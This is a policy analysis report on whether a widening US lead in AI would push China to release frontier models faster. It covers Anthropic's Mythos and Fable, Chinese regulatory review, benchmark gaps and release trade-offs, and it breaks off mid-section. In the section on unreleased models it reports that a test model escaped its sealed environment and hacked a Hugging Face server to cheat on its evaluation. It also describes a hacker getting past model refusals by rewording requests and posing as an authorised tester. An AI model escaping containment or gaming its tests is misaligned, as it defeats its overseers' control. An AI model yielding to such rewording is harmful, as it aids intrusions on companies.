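# Would a US lead of several AI model generations make China release frontier models faster?

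## The question and where it comes from

American companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies follow some way behind. This report asks whether China would release its frontier models faster than it otherwise would if the gap grew to two or three generations, where a generation is the step from one flagship model to a clearly more capable successor. The question comes from *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. Staff writer Aqib Zakaria asked two colleagues whether Beijing would rush if America were already two or three generations past Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at breaking into software.

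Lily Ottinger thought that a US lead of several model generations would make a quick, unchecked Chinese release more likely, because Beijing could reason that the Americans had already made powerful models public. If Fable, the public version of Mythos, had caused no trouble, Beijing could also conclude that releasing a Chinese equivalent would change little.

Irene Zhang also expected China to release frontier models quickly if the US lead turned into real national power. But if American models pulled ahead without doing much for the US economy or its weapons, Zhang thought China might conclude that it had time to look for other paths.

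These were spoken answers of a few sentences each, about a decision the Chinese government had not yet faced. The Beijing lab Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, its strongest model, but the host, Jordan Schneider, still considered it less capable than Mythos.

### Mythos, Glasswing and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public because of cybersecurity risks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human steering, and some of them were in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the software at the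 core of most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. Both defenders and attackers could use this skill, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block attackers.

As a stopgap, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a limited group so that its members could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries.

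The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and flatly denied that Mythos was better at finding them than other models. If weaker models that anyone can use already find much of what Mythos finds, a Chinese model at Mythos's level adds less danger than its reputation suggests. Slow patching increases the danger, however, because an unpatched flaw stays open to whoever gets the next such model.

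The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was less than three months after Anthropic judged no existing safeguard sufficient. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The difference between them is a layer of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange. When a request to Fable touches on hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

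### Open weights and guarded access

Users reach Fable over the internet, while the model stays on servers where Anthropic can watch the traffic and change the rules. This let Anthropic withdraw the model worldwide almost at once when the US government intervened, and later bring it back with different safeguards. On 12 June, within three days of the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, but it complied. It had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported trick in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted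 its order on 30 June and the service returned the next day, under what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

None of this works with open weights. A model's weights are the parameters that determine its output for a given input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, and many Chinese labs release their models this way. Once other people have copies, no government can recall them, and no provider is there to run a classifier or notice a suspicious customer. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer built in.

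People disagree about how much this matters. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, the technology writer Kevin Xu argued that models of this size need so much hardware that governments could simply police the limited number of companies able to run them. Zakaria roughly estimated that running Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, would take a dozen or so high-end chips and a couple of million dollars. That would rule out a teenager in a bedroom, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, replied that it would not rule out a criminal syndicate or North Korea. The hardware requirement limits how many people can misuse the model, but it doesn't let anyone take the model back. With guarded access, a rival can still train its own model on the answers, and users keep what they have already learned after the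 service is switched off, but the provider can at least prevent further leaks.

### Three ways to handle a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's article *China's Mythos Moment*, which has the same title as the podcast, describes what Beijing might do when a Chinese lab reaches Mythos level. Its example is a hypothetical future model, GLM 6, from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

In an unrestricted ("let it rip") release, Z.ai announces the model and posts the weights a few hours later. Security professionals discover what it can do over the following days. Officials learn of it too late to act on that model, so they tighten the rules for later ones.

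A staged release copies Glasswing. Ministries and state companies such as the national grid operator get the model first and use it to check their own systems, then trusted private firms get it, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. Xu pointed out that Anthropic started Glasswing and picked its members, whereas in China a government agency would do both. In ChinaTalk's story, officials keep evaluating GLM 6 because nobody wants to answer for what happens after release. They release it when they see American models pulling further ahead. For Zakaria's question, this suggests that an American lead might shorten a staged release without making it unrestricted.

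In the remaining scenario, a state-held model, the security services decide that the full GLM 6 is too useful as a weapon, and too dangerous in the hands of dissidents, to release. Government bodies use the full model, and the public gets a version with reduced hacking ability. Zhang, who wrote this scenario, cited "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's Cold War programme for nuclear weapons and space launch, as evidence that the state can keep a strategic project secret.

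### How a Chinese lab clears a model today

A Chinese lab already needs a kind of permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, before it releases a model to the public. Sheehan described the procedure on the podcast. The lab runs a long set of tests and files the results with the CAC. It also gives officials accounts and a direct connection to the model so they can try it themselves, but historically it has not had to hand over the weights. The lab may release the model once the CAC accepts the filing.

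Nearly all of the effort goes into checking whether the model says the wrong thing about politics or social issues. The required tests do not cover hacking, which is the more relevant danger here. Labs also do not seem to submit a new filing for every release, since the public register lists far fewer models from DeepSeek or Alibaba than those companies offer for download.

Oversight may be better in practice than the written rules suggest. Sheehan said that, at least a year or two ago, the CAC was calling in the companies' policy staff every week, sometimes just to chat, and that a lab would risk its own destruction if it surprised the regulator with a far more powerful model. Xu said that no Chinese company had ever skipped the advance notice. Zakaria was less reassured because, if regulators do not test for cyber or biological capabilities, they learn that a model is exceptional only when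 the lab tells them, and then they have to trust the lab. Ottinger had heard from Chinese researchers that labs intended to make their models only as safe as the law requires and give safety no further thought.

All of them are outsiders describing an opaque process, and they disagree about whether the CAC would know before release that a model was Mythos-level, which matters a great deal here. The procedure is also changing. The CAC had recently made the lab MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code, and Sheehan expected it to add cyber tests to the existing filing. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported that the authorities had started building a common safety test for models, partly out of concern about data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers).

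### Building, deploying, and who decides

The filing comes at the point of release, which helps show that Zakaria's word "rush" covers two kinds of behaviour. Racing to build means spending more effort to reach a capability sooner. Racing to deploy means releasing a capability sooner, more widely or with fewer checks than one otherwise would. Ottinger's answer mixes the two. It starts with open floodgates, a reason to release, and ends with a rush to catch up, which is mostly about building.

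A country can build AI models quickly without releasing them quickly, and China has done so. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, China was behind and its companies were hurrying to produce their own chatbots. According to Sheehan, they then had to hold back releases for three months, in some cases six, while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals.

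A released model earns money and attracts outside developers, which helps pay for the next one. But this is mainly a reason for the lab to move quickly. Zakaria remarked that a lab loses revenue it probably needs every week it holds back a finished model, and a ministry doesn't face that pressure. Companies also often decide for themselves whether to release their models openly. Xu called it a common misconception that Beijing dictated open source as a national strategy, and noted that a growing number of Chinese developers keep their models closed for commercial reasons.

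This makes any single release harder to interpret. If a lab publishes a powerful model quickly, that reflects Beijing's choice only if officials knew what the model could do and allowed its release. Restraint is just as ambiguous. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax had restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new flagship, M4, and would supply them only to a limited set of research institutions inside China. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company took such a step on its own or at the CAC's prompting.

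### Why the answer matters

Some people want the American lead to grow, partly for safety reasons. The fullest statement of that view is Anthropic's May essay, *2028* (2026). It argues that tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese labs that train on the output of American models could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but its safety argument should still be judged on its merits. The essay argues that in a close race, companies on both sides feel pressure to release faster and skip prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States holds a large advantage.

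The first part attributes haste to a close race, while Ottinger attributes it to a wide gap, and both could be right. A lab one step behind may hurry because it might win, and a government three steps behind may let its labs hurry because it thinks nothing they release can make matters worse. If so, a wider gap would remove one reason for haste and add another. It would also make the talks harder, because American negotiators would be asking Beijing to hold back a model weaker than those American companies already sell. It would not affect Anthropic's other reasons for wanting a lead, which concern military power and automated repression. If a large lead leaves China patient, as Zhang thought it might under some conditions, the safety argument becomes stronger.

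In the essay's favourable scenario, American labs make another advance as large as Mythos in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Defenders have the year or two in between to patch their systems. The risk they face after that depends a good deal on whether the Chinese model goes first to ministries and trusted firms or is immediately available for anyone to download.

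## How far ahead the United States is

American labs' current lead is shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 fall between two and nine months, and a Chinese state newspaper puts the difference at about 3 percent. The estimates differ mainly because people measure different things: test scores, the time a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American one, computing capacity, or the models that American labs have built but not released.

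### Test scores

The 3 percent figure appeared on 9 October in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newspaper took it from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, which had found a gap of 15 percent earlier in the year and about 9 percent in May. The latest drop came after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into one Intelligence Index. Its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model, Moonshot's October successor to Kimi K3, a score of 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, which put it fourth. Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one to fall from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights, according to 佘's (2026) column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. On 4 December, however, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary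 U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the same model 46 to 47 points, about 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models.

Part of that change may be real, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. But a finished model doesn't get eight points worse in six weeks. The two scores probably come from different versions of the index, so the move from 3 points to 11 or 12 isn't a reliable measure of how much the US lead grew. The December gap is the most recent, and it applies only to the version of the index used then.

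A small gap in scores can also hide a large gap in ability. Once two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, too few hard questions remain to separate them. Long tasks do separate them, because errors add up. A model that gets each step right with probability *p*, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, they are only 3 points apart on a single step, but on a 32-step task the first succeeds 52% of the time and the second 19%. Real models can often correct their mistakes, which makes this effect smaller but does not reverse it.

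Kimi K3 is a good example. It ranked third in the world for general ability in July, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On 22 July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.)

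A day later, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published their first results on Kimi K3's hacking skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to gain the kind of access that lets an attacker hijack a target, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. It also did much worse than those models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the top US models.

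Hacking may be an unusually weak area for Kimi K3. Chinese labs train partly on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation, but Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. The Decoder suggests that a lab could therefore gain the skills that standard tests measure without gaining the ability to break into computers. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared Kimi K3 with capabilities that American labs had built but did not fully make available to the public.

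The apparent US lead also depends on which US model is used for comparison. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published for the model, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

### Months behind

Another way to measure the lead is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

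Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January on the Epoch index, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. For hacking alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, it thought the lag had broadly held.

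Some open-weight models come from outside China, such as Amazon's Ergo, which is in Raschka's chart, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. For now the distinction between open and Chinese models makes little difference, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is both Chinese and one of the strongest open models.

The method of measuring the lag makes a bigger difference. Edwards and Emberson's lag of four months, measured by counting back to the matching American model, corresponds to 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The two estimates would agree if progress were perfectly steady, but counting back gives a shorter lag if American models have recently improved faster than usual.

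Company executives give somewhat longer estimates. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast recorded soon after Kimi K3 came out, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI put it at around six. Chhabra thought it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese labs could not distil American models, an estimate that helps Anthropic's case for a crackdown. Baker thought Chinese researchers would have very capable models even without distillation. Chan (2026) took a similar view in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony given to a House committee in April, arguing that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and pointing to original work in the Chinese labs' published papers.

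### From months to generations

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, which he called about one model generation. By that measure, a lead of two or three generations would be four to nine months, which is close to most estimates of the current US lead.

OpenAI's GPT models show how much the size of the lead depends on how a generation is defined. Epoch AI lists the release dates up to GPT-5.2. The date for GPT-5.5 is the day raesene (2026) added it to a set of security tests in *Pentest Tests*, so it was released no later than that.

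| What counts as a generation | OpenAI releases | Length of one generation | Two to three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new whole number | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) to GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 29 months | about 5 to 7 years |
| A clearly more capable model | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.5 (by 25 April 2026) | about 8.5 months | 17 to 26 months |
| Any new version number | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 (13 November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 2 months on average | 4 to 6 months |

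The middle row fits the ordinary meaning of a generation best. GPT-5.1 scored a quarter of a point above GPT-5 on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error, while GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points above GPT-5. By this definition, a lag of four to seven months is less than one generation. The United States does not yet have a lead of two or three generations, which would be close to the lead Anthropic wants or slightly longer.

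If every new version number counts as a generation, however, the US is two or three generations ahead, and Zakaria's hypothetical is already true. Predictions about whether China will rush when it is "several generations" behind should therefore give the gap in months.

### Computing capacity

The gap in computing capacity looks much wider. In the April testimony, Chan described American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and expected individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in speed and memory. The Chinese company Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting many chips into one large system, but this uses more power than comparable American systems need for the same work.

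Spending gives a rough idea of the difference. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years. These budgets don't measure how many working chips each country has, and they leave out the American chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

The United States leads by only a few months in models, despite its large lead in hardware. Chan attributed the small gap in models to more efficient model designs, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation. But a shortage of chips limits how many customers a lab can serve, and Chhabra said that Z.ai and Moonshot were already struggling to meet demand for their summer models. Chhabra also said that labs that use distillation still need computing power.

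The US government is now trying to cut off one of these routes. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. A November rule requires an export licence to ship American chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Insiders expect Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, to slip from November to the end of the year, and possibly into 2027. They also think the time between Moonshot's flagship models could grow from six months to 12 or more if the company loses all access to computers abroad.

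These are anonymous forecasts about a new rule, but they describe the most concrete way the lead could grow to two or three generations. Chan expected export controls to slow China in the near term but speed up its chip industry later. Huawei planned to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

### Unreleased models

Test scores and lags measured in months cover only models that outsiders can use, and American labs often have something better in house. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. Anthropic announced Mythos two months before it offered the public version. A newer example, described on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, is an unreleased model that OpenAI had been testing together with GPT-5.6 Sol in what it thought was a sealed environment. The system got out onto the internet and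 broke into a server of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for information that would help it cheat on the test.

No one tracks this part of the lead over time, because outsiders can't test unreleased models. The o3 and Mythos dates suggest two to four months, but the true figure could be well outside that range. It also can't simply be added to the public lead, because Chinese labs hold unreleased models too. For example, Moonshot must have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before opening access on 23 October.

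### Has China reached Mythos level?

In the spring, the US lead seemed to grow. AISI tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without help. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

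Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted in June. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it isn't much evidence about China, since GPT-5.5 is also American.

Chinese claims to have caught up came quickly. In June, Zhou Hongyi, head of the security company Qihoo 360, presented a system named Tulongfeng as a Chinese version of Mythos. *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026) reported that Zhou conceded Tulongfeng was weaker than Mythos and would match it only when combined with Qihoo's other tools. At the end of the month, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a new Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities.

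The government tests were less favorable to the Chinese models. In July, AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The gap was narrower than in 2025, but AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's failures later that month showed that open models had not yet done so.

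The American lead then widened again, at least in the rankings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed in October with Gemini 4 Argon. 佘 describes more than two months in which Chinese labs released only small, cheap models, American models took nearly every place in several top-ten lists, and people in China asked whether Chinese models could still compete. However, Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between American and Chinese models fell to 3 percent during the same months.

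Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the lull, and test results in December settled much of the argument about Mythos. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, described Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new cyber ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

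Each model made only ten attempts, so a difference of one success is too small to show which is better, and the best guess is that they are equal. The test measured whether a model can work its way through a simulated network with no defenders trying to stop it, whereas Mythos became famous for finding unknown flaws in widely used software. So a Chinese model has reached Mythos level at breaking into such networks, but we don't yet know whether it can find new flaws equally well.

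A co-founder of Z.ai predicted a Chinese model at Mythos level by the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. If the AISI result is good enough to count as Mythos level, the co-founder was right about the date, although a rival lab reached it first, and IAPS's forecast was three or four months too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and four and a half months after Mythos 5.

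The best American models had advanced further by then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, but AISI had reported a week earlier that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. In early December, China had a model at Mythos level, and the United States was perhaps half a generation to a full generation ahead, if only clear steps in ability count as generations. Zakaria asked about the same situation with a larger lead.

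### The lead as Beijing sees it

Beijing's response depends on how large it believes the US lead is. Its officials can ask Chinese labs about their unreleased models, and the labs already give the CAC access to models before release, but the officials have no such access to American labs. If they compare everything China has with what American companies have made public, they will tend to underestimate the lead. American executives know their own unreleased models but see only the Chinese models that are out, so they will tend to overestimate it. This may be one reason why Anthropic puts the lead at six to nine months and Zhang Yaqin puts it at two to three.

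In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote about AI risks in the CAC's journal. He named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Both models were public knowledge, and OpenAI was already selling the newer GPT-5.6. Chen may well know more than he publishes, so his article is weak evidence about what Beijing knows, but it does show that senior officials follow the American models that make the news.

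The perceived lead can therefore change when the real one doesn't. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos didn't put Chinese labs any further behind, but it gave Beijing a new reason to think the gap was larger. Chinese leaders could also underestimate a real lead. If they believe the 3 percent figure in their own state newspaper, they have no reason to act as though China is several generations behind, even if American labs are running models that far ahead.

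## The case that a large lead makes China release faster

Suppose the US lead does grow to two or three generations, and Beijing knows it. On ChinaTalk, Ottinger gives two reasons for China to release faster. First, comparable models are already available, so a Chinese model would add little harm. Second, a country so far behind needs to catch up. These reasons need separate tests, because a model can be dangerous to publish even when its maker badly needs customers.

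Ottinger was talking about a change in the odds. In ChinaTalk's written scenarios, published shortly before the podcast, Ottinger gave an unrestricted release a 35% chance and a staged one 45%. Zakaria gave the unrestricted release 45%, Zhang 30% and Schneider 20%. If a large American lead shifted six percentage points from the staged release to the unrestricted one, the unrestricted release would become the more likely of the two in Ottinger's forecast.

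### The premises

The argument about harm has five premises:

1. American companies have already released models more capable than the Chinese one.
2. Those releases caused no disaster.
3. A Chinese release would give attackers little that they can't already get.
4. Beijing judges a release by the harm it adds to what is already out.
5. The release brings China some benefit.

If all of this is true, China should release, and the further ahead American models are, the less a Chinese one seems to add.

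The argument about need has four:

1. A country two or three generations behind is losing users, income and influence to the leader.
2. Releasing sooner, or more openly, wins some of them back.
3. Ground lost now is hard to recover later.
4. The officials who control releases care enough about this to accept more danger.

Both arguments assume that Beijing will trade some security for some gain, but Chinese officials don't talk about it that way. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for openness in his July speech in Shanghai and then, in the next point, for security and control. A key Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. According to Webster, Beijing recognises that the two can conflict but insists on having both. Still, someone has to decide on each model, and that decision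 involves a trade-off even if officials don't acknowledge it.

### When a release pays

Let *L* be the loss to China from a serious attack. Let *p*₀ be the probability of such an attack over the next year if the model stays unreleased, and *p*₁ the probability if it comes out. *B* is what China gains from the release. On average, releasing leaves China with *B* − *p*₁*L*, and holding back leaves it with −*p*₀*L*. So release pays if

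*B* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

The right-hand side is the added harm.

Whether China gains from a release depends on how much the release raises the probability of a serious attack, not on how high that probability already is. Suppose an attack would do China 100 units of harm (*L*), a release would bring it 5 units of benefit (*B*), and the probability of an attack is 10% beforehand. If the release raises the probability to 11%, the added harm is 1 and China gains 4 overall. If the release raises it to 25%, the added harm is 15 and China loses 10 overall. China loses by releasing whenever the increase in probability exceeds *B*/*L*, which here is five percentage points.

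A larger American lead could make that rise smaller, because stronger American models might lead to a serious attack even without the Chinese release. Suppose the Chinese model would lead to one with probability *q*, independently of anything people do with American models. Releasing it changes the outcome only if no attack would have happened otherwise, so the rise is *q*(1 − *p*₀). In the bad case above, *q* is one in six. If stronger American models push *p*₀ from 10% to 40%, the rise shrinks from 15 points to 10, which is still twice what the benefit justifies. Release would be worthwhile only once *p*₀ passed 70%, when a serious attack would be likely whatever China did. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that the American releases caused no disaster.

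Substitution would support Ottinger's argument more strongly. If the people who would attack with a Chinese model are already attacking with an American one, *q* itself falls, perhaps nearly to zero. Beijing might instead take the lack of trouble after the American releases as evidence that *q* was small all along. Both possibilities depend on how freely people can use the American models.

### Does guarded access count?

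Fable was a poor test of an open-weight release because its classifiers passed risky requests to an older model, which Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* identifies as Opus 4.8. So the public got a Mythos-level model for most work and an older one for much of the hacking. Most ideas about AI safety policy rely on a small number of companies having this kind of control, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) notes, and open weights remove it. As an example of such control, Sheehan said that OpenAI had recently caught a handful of people in China using its models to produce material against American data centres.

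The best evidence on the other side is a case described by Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A hacker in Addis Ababa who was not very skilled used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got the request through by wording it more mildly. Uren concludes that a model cannot tell a criminal from a security professional without knowing more about the user, and that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

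For ordinary hacking, then, substitution is already close to complete. But both models were older than Mythos, and neither had the classifiers that Anthropic later built for Fable, so the case is little evidence of whether an attacker can get Mythos-level help from a guarded service. The way around Fable's safeguards that came to light in June suggests that a determined attacker sometimes can, until the company blocks the method.

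A lead of two or three generations could also weaken American safeguards. If American companies kept routing risky requests to an older model, that model would eventually be as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anyone could then get Mythos-level help from an American service without tricking it, and a Chinese model at that level would add much less to what people could already get. This would happen only if the companies left their older models lightly guarded, which they may or may not choose to do.

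DeepSeek's own rules include something close to the harm argument. Under a policy it published on 3 December, it compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers. If the model is weaker than the best open one, DeepSeek can publish the weights under standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but not the best closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its guardrails and get approval from an ethics committee. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek can publish only after documenting a safety margin below its red lines. The company rates hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control separately, so a model can be in the lowest tier for one and the highest for another.

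Under these rules, a larger American lead would loosen the limits on DeepSeek somewhat. A model that would match today's best closed systems would fall short if those systems were two generations better, so it would drop from the strictest tier to the middle one. It could not drop to the lowest tier, because open-weight models set that threshold. The release that does most to relax the limits on the next Chinese model is therefore another open-weight release, and since the autumn the obvious one has been Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rules are voluntary and apply to only one company, and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

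### How much a quiet period proves

When Ottinger spoke in July, the public had been able to use Fable for less than a month in total. A month without a disaster is weak evidence. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that Beijing thinks it equally likely that models like Fable are safe, with a 1% chance of causing a serious attack each month, or dangerous, with a 10% chance. Each quiet month makes the dangerous possibility a little less likely:

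| Quiet months | Probability that the models are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 6 | 36% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 24 | 9% |

A large lead supports Ottinger's argument here. If the United States is two or three generations ahead, American models at the Chinese level have been out for roughly two years. Two uneventful years would be fairly good evidence, but only about closed models with safeguards. The sceptics Epoch AI described pointed to the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5, which was also closed. Beijing would learn much more from an uneventful year with Kimi K3.1 Pro available to download, but that year has barely begun.

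### Whose systems are exposed

Chinese systems might be harmed even if American ones were not. The partners named in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* are all American. They include the big technology companies, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation. Claude is officially unavailable in China. In ChinaTalk's unrestricted-release scenario, the attacks hit leading Chinese companies hardest because Mythos has already helped America and its allies secure their systems. Zakaria added that China's state-owned companies are known for poor security and might be the first victims.

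The difference is probably smaller than the scenario suggests. Chinese companies also run Linux and Windows, and they benefit from the same fixes if they install the updates. American defences also have large gaps. According to War on the Rocks, under 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos found had been patched, and Just Security pointed to schools, hospitals and utilities, in the United States and abroad, that cannot afford modern defences. But Glasswing doesn't help software that only Chinese organisations use. Each further American model generation gives American defenders another round of fixes that don't cover this software, so a larger lead could increase the harm a Chinese release does to China.

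A large US lead also gives Beijing a reason to want a strong model of its own quickly. Chinese officials fear that someone will use Mythos against them and resent having no access to it, according to The Next Web. But they could meet much of this need by giving a Chinese model to ministries and state companies without releasing it publicly. The Jamestown Foundation stresses that government, financial and military users value the weights because they can then run a model offline on classified data, and a lab can give them the weights privately.

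Smaller defenders gain from public weights. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards got in the way. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). This benefit is part of *B*, and it also lowers *p*₁ because faster defence stops some attacks.

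### The dispute over open weights

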